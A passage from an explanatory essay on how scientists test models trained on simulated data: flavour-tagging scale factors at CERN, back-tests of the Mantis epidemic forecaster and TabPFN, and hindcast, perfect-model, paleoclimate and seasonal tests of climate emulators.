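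The resulting scale factors for GN2 ranged from 0.9 to 1.3. The table gives the relative uncertainty of the measured efficiency for medium-momentum jets (60 to 140 GeV) in three of the six score ranges.

| Simulated b-jets in the score range | Statistical | Systematic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 65% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Next 5% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Lowest-scoring 10% | 3.0% | 7.3% | 7.8% |

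For the lowest-scoring jets at low momentum, the total uncertainty reached 25%.

More collisions would barely reduce the uncertainty in the first row, because it is mostly systematic. Much of this systematic uncertainty comes from the simulation of top-quark production, which the measurement relies on. The physicists estimated that part by repeating the fit with altered simulations, including one that used the program Herwig instead of Pythia to model how quarks turn into jets. The stated uncertainty would not include an error that all these simulations share.

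The simulation was less accurate for jets without bottom quarks. In most score ranges, a separate measurement gave scale factors of 1.3 to 1.5 for mistaking light jets for b-jets, so these mistakes were 30% to 50% more common in real data than in simulation. Checking only the efficiency would not have revealed this.

CMS, another experiment at the collider, compared three ways of measuring scale factors for classifiers that identify very fast-moving particles decaying into two heavy quarks (*Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in Lorentz-boosted topologies in proton-proton collisions*, 2025). The results agreed within their uncertainties, and the physicists combined them.

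A scale factor corrects only how often jets fall in a given score range. *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* (2025) instead shifts the simulated scores until their distribution matches the real data, so physicists don't have to use fixed thresholds.

These corrections can also go out of date. *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026) describes classifiers that help decide which collisions CMS records. They were trained on simulations of a detector in ideal condition at the start of a multi-year run. Radiation damage and hardware failures have degraded the real detector since then, so physicists must keep checking the classifiers against new collisions.

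## Testing forecasts against real records

Validators test epidemic forecasting models on past epidemics because they cannot run new trials on demand, as they can with a robot. In a back-test, they choose a past date, give the model only the data that forecasters had on that date, and compare its forecast with what happened next. They repeat this for many dates and places. Because the outcomes are real rather than simulated, a back-test can reveal errors that a model shares with its simulator.

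### Data as they stood on the day

Early figures are often incomplete. Suppose admissions hold steady at 1,000 a week, but 20% of the reports arrive a week late. The latest figure is then always 800, so admissions always appear to have just fallen. Testing a model on the final figures leaves out this false drop, so the model will probably score better than it would in real use.

The latest data can have large gaps. In *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), a weekly forecast from the CDC, the US public health agency, 28 states and territories had reports from fewer than 80% of their hospitals for the latest week. Because early data can be incomplete, the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University keeps every version of its data as first reported. "If you train a forecasting model on finalized and cleaned-up data, you're cheating," its co-founder Roni Rosenfeld said in Federoff's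 *Delphi Group Uses Data To Forecast the Flu and Other Epidemics* (2026).

Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, used archived CDC snapshots to test the betting market Polymarket on US measles cases, matching each price with the case count that was public at the time. Researchers can also measure how much gaps in the early data affect results. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) compares the weekly results that health officials received in winter 2025 with a later analysis of the complete data, and concludes that the real-time results held up reasonably well.

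### Baselines and scores

An average error of 50 deaths a week would be poor for Wyoming but good for California at the height of a pandemic. Validators therefore often divide a model's mean absolute error by that of a simple baseline, which forecasts that the latest value will continue. A ratio of 0.65 means that the model's average error is 35% smaller than the baseline's.

This baseline is harder to beat than it looks. Many models in the CDC's COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from independent teams, did worse than the baseline during the first two years of the pandemic. In Dudley and Magdaleno's measles test, a standard statistical model that used only past counts also beat the market every month, even though traders could use those counts and any other information they found.

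Absolute error ignores the stated uncertainty. The weighted interval score (WIS) takes it into account. Suppose a forecast gives a median m and K intervals, where interval k runs from lₖ to uₖ and should contain the outcome with probability 1 − αₖ. If the outcome is y, the score for one interval is

ISₖ = (uₖ − lₖ) + (2/αₖ) max(lₖ − y, 0) + (2/αₖ) max(y − uₖ, 0),

and the weighted interval score is

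WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) ISₖ] / (K + ½).

Lower scores are better. An interval's score rises with its width and with how far the outcome falls outside it. No forecast has a better average score than one that states the true quantiles. The table compares two forecasts of weekly admissions that have the same median.

| Forecast | Median | 50% interval | 95% interval | WIS if 110 patients arrive | WIS if 180 arrive |
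|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100 | 80 to 120 | 50 to 170 | 7.2 | 49.2 |
| Wide | 100 | 60 to 140 | 0 to 240 | 12.4 | 42.4 |

A validator should report coverage as well as WIS, because WIS combines accuracy and calibration in one number. As with inference networks, correct overall coverage can hide failures in particular cases, so the validator should check coverage separately for the weeks around an epidemic's turning points. The CDC notes that its combined influenza forecasts have been among the most accurate in past seasons, but may not reliably predict rapid changes.

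### Mantis on seven kinds of record

In *Mantis*, Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2026) back-tested the forecaster of the same name on six diseases and on a broader measure, the share of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness. They trained the network, which has about 150 million parameters, on more than 400 million simulated days and no real data, and did not adjust it for any test.

The main test used weekly COVID-19 deaths in the 50 US states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico from April 2020 to November 2021. Dudley and colleagues compared Mantis with forecasts that teams had submitted to the CDC hub at the time, including an ensemble of dozens of submissions. In the other tests, they compared it with three kinds of model that they fitted themselves and refitted as new data arrived: exponential smoothing, a seasonal statistical model called SARIMA, and a recurrent neural network called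 an LSTM. The table gives errors and interval scores relative to the simple baseline, with the best competing result on each measure.

| Record | Error, Mantis | Error, best rival | WIS, Mantis | WIS, best rival | Coverage of Mantis's 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 91% |
| Local influenza admissions | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 92% |
| Influenza-like illness | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 89% |
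| Dengue | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 90% |
| Smallpox | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.04 | 87% |
| Scarlet fever | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 91% |
| Hepatitis B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 90% |

The COVID-19 result is best read as a tie between Mantis and the CDC ensemble. Mantis had a slightly lower error, while the ensemble had a slightly better interval score. The test included about 22,800 forecasts, but they were far from independent because neighbouring states and successive weeks share the same epidemic. The period had only about four national waves of deaths, and one unusual wave could reverse a difference of 0.01. Even a tie is impressive, since the hub's teams refitted their models every week and could correct odd forecasts by hand.

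A model that only ties with an ensemble can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Dudley and Magdaleno tested for this by mixing Polymarket's influenza forecasts with those of the CDC's influenza ensemble and finding the weights that gave the best score. The best mixture gave the market no weight on two of three scores and 18% on the third, where the gain was negligible. The same calculation could show whether Mantis would improve an ensemble.

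Mantis was somewhat overconfident in all seven tests. Its 95% intervals missed 8% to 13% of outcomes instead of 5%. This matters for the health department in the earlier example because it would open a ward whenever the 90th percentile of Mantis's forecast exceeded 500 admissions. The test on influenza admissions covered only regions of Michigan in 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence about how well calibrated that percentile is for whole states.

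### Where the tests were weak

Outside the COVID-19 test, Mantis was compared with three standard models, which were not the strongest rivals available. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten seasons of forecasts that teams submitted to the CDC's FluSight challenge, including six for influenza-like illness. Comparing Mantis with those forecasts would be a more demanding test.

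Dudley and colleagues also tried general-purpose forecasting networks, including Chronos, but left them out of the results because they were not competitive. A newer version, Chronos-2, may be competitive. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports that the model beat the ensemble of RespiCast, a European forecasting hub, at longer horizons, especially for acute respiratory infections. In *EpiCastBench*, Panja, Li and colleagues (2026) compared Chronos-2 with 14 other models on 40 epidemic data sets, but they did not include Mantis.

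Dudley and colleagues also excluded any series with at least 10% of its values missing, which removed many of the poorest records and most states from the historical tests. This is a sensible way to avoid scoring a model against bad data, but they recommend Mantis for places with sparse or delayed reporting, which often have patchy records.

The recorded hepatitis B counts mostly fluctuate around a steady level, as Dudley and colleagues acknowledge. This makes them an easier test than the disease would suggest, since infection can last for years and the longest average infectious period in the simulator was 10 days. If the counts were just a constant average plus independent, normally distributed noise, a model that always predicted the average would get a relative error of 0.71 without using any information about infection. The baseline's errors would be √2 times as large as that model's,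 because the baseline would carry forward the noise in the latest value. Mantis got 0.85, and all four models were between 0.82 and 0.86, so the test hardly distinguishes between them.

Mantis made a serious timing error that its dengue score does not show. The data came from one Brazilian state, Alagoas, where Mantis forecast the 2004 surge at about the right height but 18 weeks too early. A health department that relied on this forecast could have hired staff and then let them go before the patients arrived. Dudley and colleagues attribute the error to the lack of inputs other than case counts, which is plausible because case counts contain no direct information about the weather or the number of mosquitoes. To judge a forecaster for staffing decisions, a validator would have to score the timing of peaks separately.

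Mantis's forecasts of COVID-19 deaths were also unusually poor in Vermont. In that state's records, hospital admissions lagged well behind deaths, which Dudley and colleagues suspect was a reporting problem. In the simulator, patients always enter hospital before they die, so Mantis had learned to treat admissions as an early sign of deaths. A second version of Mantis uses only death data as input. Running both versions on Vermont's records would show whether the admissions data caused the poor forecasts.

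Comparing relative errors across forecast horizons can also mislead, because the baseline usually gets less accurate further ahead. If the baseline's average error is 20 deaths at four weeks and 40 at eight, a model's relative error can fall from 0.70 to 0.65 even though its own average error rises from 14 deaths to 26. Dudley and colleagues report that Mantis had a lower relative error eight weeks ahead than any hub model had four weeks ahead. They also report that Mantis's absolute error at eight weeks was lower than the median hub model's at four, which is a more informative comparison.

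### Simulated, real and mixed training data

Dudley and colleagues ran two ablations on Mantis, changing one part of the system at a time to see how much it contributed. In the first, they trained a network with about 200 times fewer parameters on the same simulated data. Its error on COVID-19 deaths was 89% higher than Mantis's. In the second, they kept Mantis's design but trained it only on real COVID-19 data, adding new observations as the pandemic went on. This version's error was 262% higher than the original's.

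The second result shows how much the simulations helped this network, but it does not show that simulated data are generally better than real data. Twenty weeks of deaths from 52 places give only 1,040 data points, far too few for a network with 150 million parameters. Models designed for small data sets did much better with real data. One of them, UMass-MechBayes, had a relative error of 0.67 in the main test, almost the same as Mantis's. Neither ablation tested a mixture of real and simulated data.

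Researchers had used simulated epidemics to train forecasters before Mantis. In *TDEFSI*, Wang, Chen and Marathe (2020) extended DEFSI, their 2019 system. US surveillance data on influenza-like illness came mostly at the level of states or larger regions, but local officials needed county forecasts. Wang and colleagues simulated influenza spreading through realistic contact networks, which gave them the county figures that the real records lacked. They then trained a recurrent neural network to turn state reports into county forecasts.

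Wang and colleagues tested their network on real records from two states. Its state forecasts were about as good as those of existing methods or better, and its county forecasts were clearly better. However, four of the five methods it was compared with could not forecast counties directly, which made the county test easier to win. They also found that the network worked better in new conditions if the training simulations included public-health interventions.

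Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, tested a mixture of real and synthetic training data, which the Mantis experiments left out. They trained transformer networks on records of earlier respiratory diseases, on synthetic outbreaks, or on both, and had them forecast weekly COVID-19 cases in US states. Networks trained with synthetic data were more accurate than those trained on real records alone, and networks trained on both did best overall. Forecasting each genetic variant of the virus separately also helped. Several models beat the CDC hub's ensemble. This is better evidence for simulated data than Mantis's ablation, because the networks trained on real data could learn from other diseases instead of starting with only a few months of COVID-19 data.

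Good results on simulated outbreaks do not necessarily carry over to real ones. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, November 2026) illustrates this with two forecasting methods based on the same epidemic equations. One was a conventional mechanistic model that simulates the epidemic many times and keeps the runs closest to the data. The other used a neural network trained to satisfy the equations.

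On two synthetic outbreaks, the mechanistic model and the network both did better than a baseline forecast of no change. The mechanistic model was slightly more accurate than the network, whose forecasts were overconfident. On deaths from London's first COVID-19 wave, the network was more accurate than the mechanistic model, but both did worse than the baseline. Someone who had used the synthetic results to choose a method for the London data would have picked the less accurate one, and would not have expected either to do worse than the baseline.

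Rama and colleagues attribute the poor London results to the deliberately simple equations, which left out interventions and changes in behaviour. Both methods also assumed R0 was between 1.3 and 3. Under these equations, an epidemic can shrink only after enough people have been infected. London's epidemic shrank during lockdown, when most residents had not yet had the virus. The synthetic outbreaks came from nearly the same equations as the forecasts, so testing on them could not reveal this problem.

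### Hindsight in the simulator

If a forecasting model is trained on real records, those records may include the epidemic used to test it. Mantis avoids this form of contamination because its training data contain no real outbreaks. But its developers built the simulator after the COVID-19 pandemic, so their knowledge of the disease could have influenced the design.

There is some evidence that knowledge of COVID-19 shaped the simulator. Dudley and colleagues cite COVID-19 studies from 2022 and 2023 for the latent period and the loss of immunity. In their simulator, the share of cases that authorities detect often rises over 30 to 365 days, a period they label "days to max testing", while reporting delays get shorter. This resembles what happened in 2020, and a designer working in 2019 might not have thought to include it.

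The simulator did not simply copy COVID-19, however. Its basic transmission and recovery rates for infections that spread between people imply an R0 of at most about 2.4 before seasonal changes, while the early COVID-19 estimates discussed above ranged from about 2 to 5.5. Mantis also forecast smallpox and scarlet fever more accurately than its rivals did, and the records for those diseases, from the early twentieth century, are less likely to have influenced the simulator.

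Developers can also introduce hindsight by keeping whichever design scores best on the test records. Dudley and colleagues advanced each simulated epidemic in whole-day steps because, in their words, "we found that it improved performance". They do not say which data they used to measure this. If they used the real test records, those records are no longer a fully independent test.

One way to reduce the problem would be to rebuild the simulator using only studies published before 2020, train a new copy of Mantis and repeat the COVID-19 test. Training takes about two days on a single graphics processor, so this would be affordable. The people who chose the studies would still know how the pandemic went, but a large drop in accuracy would suggest that hindsight had contributed to the original result.

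### Forecasts filed in advance

Developers cannot use hindsight in a forecast they file before the outcome is known. Forecasting hubs collect such forecasts from many teams in a common format and score them all on the same data. In January 2026, Dudley and colleagues wrote that Mantis was contributing to a new local hub in Michigan for the 2025–26 respiratory virus season and that they would also submit it to the CDC's hub.

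Neither the January paper nor the same group's August description of the Reservoir simulator gives any scores from those forecasts. Mantis is also missing from the CDC's influenza list for 11 February 2026, which names 37 forecasts from 29 groups. The list covers only one week and leaves out any submissions that were not eligible for the ensemble. It includes InfluPaint, from the University of North Carolina, which is probably the model that Lemaitre and Lessler (2026) trained partly on simulated influenza seasons and describe in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*.

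The website Wizwand reproduces an apparently later version of the Mantis abstract, which raises the totals to 78 rival models and 16 diseases. According to Dudley, Magdaleno and Eisenberg, public health agencies in several countries now use Mantis to support outbreak awareness. The added diseases broaden the evidence, but it still comes from back-tests, and agencies can adopt a model before anyone knows how accurate it is in use.

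A good season in a hub would still be limited evidence of a model's skill. The states share much of each influenza season, so one winter is closer to a single trial than to fifty. It would also provide little evidence about a new pathogen, where Dudley and colleagues expect Mantis to be most useful. To test that, developers would have to keep a fixed version of the model running and submit its forecasts from the first weeks of the next outbreak.

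### Synthetic tables, real data sets

Other kinds of prediction are easier to test because the answers already exist. Dudley, Magdaleno and Eisenberg cite TabPFN as another success of training on synthetic data. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues described it in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025). TabPFN learned from synthetic tables to predict missing values in a column, such as whether each patient has a disease. Given a real table with some of those values filled in, it predicts the rest without further training.

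A validator can withhold some known answers from many real tables and compare TabPFN's predictions with those of models fitted to each table. If TabPFN was trained only on synthetic tables, it cannot have memorised the withheld answers. But its developers could still tune the table generator to public data sets, just as epidemic modellers could tune a simulator to COVID-19. A fair test therefore needs tables that the developers did not use when designing the generator. If they add real tables to the training data, they must also check that it contains no test tables or copies of them.

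How much a good score shows depends on which tables were tested and how the validator hid the answers. Hollmann and colleagues' main results are for tables with up to 10,000 rows, so they are weak evidence about larger ones. Suppose a hospital has records from 2015 to 2024 and wants predictions for 2025. If the validator hides the answers in randomly chosen rows, the model can use some patients from 2024 to predict others from the same year. In practice, it would have to predict next year's patients from earlier ones, and treatments or admission rules may have changed by then. Hiding all the answers from 2023 and 2024 would match the intended use more closely.

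## Judging climate models under conditions not yet observed

Validators have to rely on indirect tests of long-term climate projections. An epidemic forecaster finds out within weeks whether a forecast was right, but an engineer designing a storm drain that will still be in use in 2090 can't wait to see that year's climate. No weather record covers a world with as much carbon dioxide as is expected by then.

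Climate simulators solve equations for the air and the ocean, with approximate rules for processes too small for their grids, such as clouds. They are slow, so researchers also train emulators, which are neural networks that reproduce a simulator's output much faster. A projection from an emulator rests on two separate claims: that the emulator reproduces its simulator, and that the simulator is right about the world. The total error is the sum of the two errors:

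emulator − world = (emulator − simulator) + (simulator − world).

Suppose the real warming will be 3.0°C. If the simulator projects 3.4°C and the emulator falls 0.4°C short of that, the emulator's projection is right by luck, and an emulator that matched the simulator more closely would be less accurate. If the simulator projects 2.6°C, the same shortfall doubles the error from 0.4°C to 0.8°C.

*CAMulator* (Chapman, Schreck and colleagues, 2025) describes an emulator of the atmosphere simulator CAM6, which drizzles too often. The emulator's share of dry days is nearly double that of CAM6 and much closer to observations, so on this measure it scores well against observations but poorly against CAM6. However, it inherited CAM6's tendency to concentrate too much of the total rainfall in a narrow range of rain rates.

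### Hindcasts

A hindcast is a back-test for a climate model:

1. Train or tune the model on data up to a cut-off year.
2. Run it through later years with the observed outside influences, such as greenhouse gases or sea surface temperatures.
3. Compare its averages, variability and trends with the record. The weather on particular days need not match.

Forecasts of El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific, can be tested more strictly because the event returns every few years. Ham, Kim and Luo (2019) had too few observed events to train a neural network on those alone, so in *Deep learning for multi-year ENSO forecasts* they trained it first on climate simulations and then on reconstructed observations from 1871 to 1973. On data from 1984 onwards, it gave skilful forecasts up to a year and a half ahead. Simulations can therefore help make up for a short record, although the network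 did not learn from simulations alone.

Later work has been less favourable to simulated training data. *Diffusion Models Bridge Deep Learning and Physics in ENSO Forecasting* (2025) reports that a network first trained on simulations had skill for only 7 months, while one trained only on reconstructed observations had skill for about twice as long. It attributes the difference to biases in the simulated El Niños. In *Long-term prediction of ENSO with physics-guided Deep Echo State Networks* (2026), a small network trained on data from 1958 to 1999 matched or beat both physical and deep-learning models on 2002–2023, but its skill dropped sharply for June and July. Gan, Chen and colleagues found in *Explore the Ideology of Deep Learning in ENSO Forecasts* (2026) that forecasts deteriorate in spring.

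The current El Niño may test these networks outside the range of the observational record. Hausfather (2026) reported in *The Strongest El Niño Ever* that 14 seasonal forecast models predicted a median peak of 3.6°C in July, compared with the previous record of 2.75°C. The Climate Prediction Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* of 8 October 2026 put the chance of a record event in October–December at 83%. A network trained only on observations has no example of an event that strong in its training data.

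*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared a hindcast with a test under warmer conditions for eight AI models of the atmosphere from six groups. These models learned from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines past observations with a weather model, rather than from simulations, but they face the same problem of extrapolation. The training data ran from 1979 to 2014, and the hindcast covered 2015–2024 with observed sea surface temperatures as input. For the warmer test, the groups raised the temperature of the whole sea surface by 2°C or 4°C. There are no observations of such conditions, but physical models consistently show that the land would warm more than the sea.

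| Models | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to a warmer sea |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM, DLESyM | captured fairly well | land warms more than sea |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | captured fairly well | no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle, MD-1.5 | underestimated | land cools |

The first row includes two versions of NeuralGCM. DLESyM had an advantage in the hindcast because its training data included the first year and a half of the test period.

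Performance on the recent trend was somewhat informative, since the three models that underestimated the trend also had the least plausible response to a warmer sea. However, it did not reveal the missing land effect in the two ArchesWeather models. Average errors over the past were even less informative, because most of the AI models had smaller ones than GFDL-CM4, a conventional physical model that did produce the expected warming over land. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) concludes that success on the historical period is necessary but not sufficient.

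Henn and colleagues excluded carbon dioxide from the inputs because it rises so steadily that a network can use it to tell the date and memorise when particular El Niños happened. They think this is why ACE2.1-ERA5 missed the warming trend, which a similar version with carbon dioxide had captured. A good hindcast can therefore come from a network that uses an input to tell the date rather than to model its effect on the climate.

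An emulator's training data can also contaminate the test if they include simulations of the warmer 2050s. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) avoids this by training emulators only on simulations of 1850–2014 and then testing them on 2015–2023.

### One climate model as a stand-in for reality

A perfect-model test supplies the missing future by treating one climate model as the real world. It resembles running a network in a held-out simulator, except that the method under test also sees the held-out model's past. Immorlano, Eyring and colleagues (2023), in *Transferring climate change physical knowledge*, used it to check a method for projecting temperature maps from greenhouse-gas levels:

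1. Train a separate network to imitate each of 22 climate models from 1850 to 2098.
2. Set one climate model aside as the stand-in for reality.
3. Adjust the other 21 networks using only the stand-in's temperatures for 1850–2022.
4. Project the years up to 2098 and compare the result with what the stand-in produced.
5. Repeat with each of the 22 models as the stand-in.

Predictions of global warming for 2081–2098 under a moderate-emissions scenario were off by an average of 0.28°C. Immorlano and colleagues then adjusted all the networks to real temperatures and projected warming of 2.61°C by 2098 relative to 1850–1900, with a 5–95% range of 2.36 to 3.03°C. The unadjusted climate models gave 2.98°C, with a range of 2.28 to 4.13°C.

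The perfect-model test was easier than the real task because each stand-in supplied 173 years of temperatures. The real adjustment used only 1979–2022, because earlier maps had too many gaps. Immorlano and colleagues also quadrupled the learning rate for the real data, so the test did not use exactly the procedure that produced the published projection. Repeating the test with 44 years of data and the higher learning rate would be a fairer check.

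The published range may also be too narrow. If the errors in the perfect-model test were normally distributed around zero, their average size of 0.28°C would imply a 90% range about 1.15°C wide, but the published range is 0.67°C wide. It measures the spread of the adjusted networks' estimates, and networks with the same design, trained on the same temperatures, can all make similar errors.

Related climate models can make the test easier still, since a close relative of the stand-in may remain among the other 21. Immorlano and colleagues found that shared ancestry made no difference to their results. *GCMagicc v1* (2026) uses a stricter test for its emulator. It sorts 32 models into 13 families by the first four characters of their names and withholds whole families. According to the paper, even this test measures how well the emulator generalises to a withheld family of models, not to the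 real world.

Most climate models project that the eastern tropical Pacific will warm more than the west, but observations since the mid-twentieth century show the opposite, and Immorlano and colleagues cite evidence that these observations fall outside the models' range. If the models share an error in how the Pacific responds to greenhouse gases, every stand-in contains that error, and a method can pass all 22 rounds without correcting it.

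### Warming the sea surface

Developers can also test an emulator against its own simulator in a warmer world. Chapman and colleagues trained CAMulator on CAM6 output for 1979–2010, then ran both models with sea surface temperatures from the year 2000 and with those temperatures raised uniformly by 2°C and 4°C. The comparison uses CAM6 output as the reference, so it tests only whether the emulator reproduces its simulator.

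CAMulator remained stable in every run. Its surface temperatures followed CAM6 well with the unaltered sea surface and fairly well at 2°C, but its response was too weak at 4°C. In both warmer runs it was too cold in the northern winter, with the largest errors near the poles and over sea ice. Westerly winds over the North Atlantic strengthened in CAM6 but showed little sign of strengthening in CAMulator.

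Chapman and colleagues attribute the cold bias mainly to missing ice. When sea ice melts, dark water absorbs sunlight that the ice would have reflected, and more heat escapes from the sea into the air. CAMulator has no variable for ice, and the training years included only limited changes in ice. More training on the same years would probably not fix the bias.

The failure also shows how much physical constraints can do. After every six-hour step, CAMulator adjusts its pressure, rainfall and temperature so that the global totals of dry air, water and energy balance. For energy, the rule is

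change in atmospheric energy = net energy entering at the top − net energy passing into the surface.

A version of CAMulator without these adjustments lost air, water and energy and drifted into a faulty climate within the first month. A validator should therefore check these balances, which requires no observations of the future. But a model that passes this check can still simulate the wrong climate. CAMulator predicts the energy flows itself, so they can balance at wrong values. Regional errors can also cancel out, leaving the global total correct.

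### A climate from 6,000 years ago

Past climates offer conditions that differ from today's without requiring a guess about the future. In the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently across the seasons. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (Subel and Zanna, 2026) used this period to test ocean emulators.

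Researchers trained an emulator on 3,500 months of pre-industrial climate simulated by CESM2. They then drove it with the sunlight, winds and surface heat flow from CESM2's mid-Holocene run, and compared the resulting changes in the ocean with those in CESM2. In the mid-Holocene run, at most 0.01% of temperature and salinity values in any region fell outside the training range, compared with up to 0.7% in a run with rising carbon dioxide. The test therefore assesses the emulator's response to new conditions separately from the harder problem of handling extreme values.

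The heat flow and winds already contain some information about the ocean changes being predicted, because CESM2 calculated them together with its ocean. Subel and Zanna therefore built two simpler models for comparison. One is a linear regression that predicts each column of water from the surface conditions directly above it. The other is a neural network that takes surface conditions everywhere as input, but not the state of the ocean. The table gives the correlation between each model's predicted changes and those in CESM2.

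| Change between the two climates | Emulator | Local regression | Surface-only network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal temperature range, Pacific, top 500 m | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Size of temperature fluctuations, whole ocean, top 200 m | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Average temperature, tropical Pacific, top 1,000 m | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Average temperature, Atlantic, top 150 m | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

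The first two rows are good evidence that the emulator learned something about how the ocean behaves. The last two are weaker evidence, because a surface-only network with no ocean state did about as well. The emulator underestimated the size of the changes, but by less than that network did. In the Pacific, its changes in average temperature were 62% as large as CESM2's, compared with 38% for the surface-only network. Between 200 and 1,000 metres, the global correlation for average temperature was only 0.01. The emulator did not reproduce the slow cooling of the deeper ocean, which is a serious weakness for projections that span centuries.

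Subel and Zanna also tested versions of the emulator from different stages of training. A lower error on the pre-industrial climate did not predict a better response to the mid-Holocene, and the response eventually got worse as training continued. A developer who chose a version by that error alone could easily have picked one with a worse response. Chapman and colleagues chose their final version of CAMulator by how well it matched CAM6's present-day rainfall and temperature, so it may not be the version that responds best to warming.

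The right answers in this test also came from a simulator. Researchers can check CESM2's simulation of the mid-Holocene only against indirect evidence, such as chemical traces of past temperatures, and converting those traces into temperatures can require strong assumptions.

### Emergent constraints and the seasons

An emergent constraint uses differences between climate models to relate something measurable now to something in the future. For example, climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, ranges from 1.8°C to 5.6°C in the latest generation of models. An analyst could plot each model's sensitivity against its temperature contrast between summer and winter. Suppose models with a contrast of 10°C have an average sensitivity of 3.0°C, and sensitivity rises by 0.5°C with each extra degree of contrast. If the real contrast is 9°C, the estimated sensitivity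 is 2.5°C.

The correlation across models may be a coincidence, and the risk grows with the number of measurements an analyst tries. It is also greater when the models are related. With 32 independent models, a correlation above about 0.35 would count as significant at the 5% level. If the 32 models are so closely related that they behave like 13 independent ones, the threshold is about 0.55. Analysts can reduce the risk by naming a physical mechanism before they look for the correlation, and by testing the correlation on models that weren't used to find it. Immorlano and colleagues add that the result depends heavily on which models the analyst includes, and that it assumes a linear relationship where many climate feedbacks are nonlinear.

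Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, applied similar reasoning to emulators. They proposed training on one season and testing on the others, because the change from winter to summer is large, real and already in the data. Their benchmark measures the size of the shift as well as the error. For the shift, they use the energy distance between the two sets of conditions X and Y:

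2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

where X′ and Y′ are further independent draws from the same sets. It is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.54 if their means differ by 1 and 1.94 if they differ by 2.

Some seasons are also harder to predict than others, so Stanley-Clamp and colleagues divided the error of a network trained on another season by the error of the same kind of network trained on the test season. They trained 336 networks of seven designs to emulate small-scale processes such as clouds, which gave 1,008 tests on unfamiliar seasons. The relative error generally grew with the energy distance in every region and for every design.

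A simple physical model of surface radiation, with 38 adjustable parameters, lost the least accuracy in unfamiliar seasons but was the least accurate in the familiar one. Validators therefore need to look at a model's absolute error as well as its relative error, which is its error in unfamiliar conditions divided by its error in familiar ones. A model with an error of 10 in both conditions has a relative error of 1, the ideal value, while a model whose error rises from 2 to 6 has a relative error of 3 despite being more accurate in both.

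Stanley-Clamp and colleagues checked whether seasons can stand in for climate change by giving up to 200 network designs a simpler task, predicting monthly rainfall. They trained each design on the cooler season and tested it on the warmer one, then trained it again on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. Designs that did better in the seasonal test also tended to do better in the later period, and the link was statistically significant in three of four regions. This supports using the seasonal test to compare designs, but not to estimate how large the error will be in 2090. The test may overstate that error because an emulator in real use will have trained on all four seasons, or understate it because the hottest conditions of a warmer world may lie beyond any season on record.

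### Whether success on the past carries over

One argument against relying on a climate model's past success is that modellers adjust uncertain parameters, such as those for clouds, partly to match the historical climate. Agreement with that climate is therefore not an independent test. Different parameter settings can also match it equally well. Suppose greenhouse gases add 3.5 watts of heating per square metre, and air pollution removes either 0.5 or 1.5 watts by reflecting sunlight. A model that warms by 0.4°C per watt reproduces a past warming of 1.2°C with the weaker pollution effect, and so does one that warms by 0.6°C per watt with the stronger effect. If greenhouse heating rises to 6 watts and the pollution disappears, the first model gives 2.4°C of warming and the second gives 3.6°C.

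Immorlano and colleagues considered whether their method uses the temperature record twice, since the climate models had already been tuned before the networks were trained on observed temperatures. They reply that a climate model's fixed structure prevents it from using all the information in the record, so a flexible network can still learn more from it. This is a good reason to train on the record again, but it doesn't make the record an independent test of the result.

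The case for relying on past success is that the laws of physics will not change. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues argue that mass, momentum and energy are conserved in every season and every future climate, so only the inputs change, not how they relate to outcomes. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* argues that climate change also alters that relationship.

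The disagreement seems to depend on what the model includes. When there is more carbon dioxide, the same air temperature and humidity correspond to a different flow of heat to space. For a network without carbon dioxide as an input, the relationship it learned therefore changes even though the physics is the same. A similar change occurs for CAMulator when ice disappears. The argument from shared physics is therefore strongest for simulators that calculate the relevant process explicitly, and weakest for emulators that have learned a correlation instead. It is also weaker for clouds, which even simulators represent with approximate, tuned rules, and which contribute much of the uncertainty about future warming.

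A climate model can deserve more trust for some projections than for others, because adequacy depends on the purpose. A good hindcast, together with well-understood physics, supports fairly strongly the projection that land will warm more than the sea. A good hindcast is much weaker support for a precise figure for global warming in 2090, because that figure depends on how clouds respond to temperatures outside the record.

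## Finding what the simulator left out

CAMulator's errors over melting ice were easy to explain because its developers knew it had no variable for ice. In other cases nobody knows what a simulator lacks, and the omission may matter only in rare situations that no trial or back-test has yet included. A model trained on that simulator has a blind spot in those situations and errs without warning.

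### Situations that look the same

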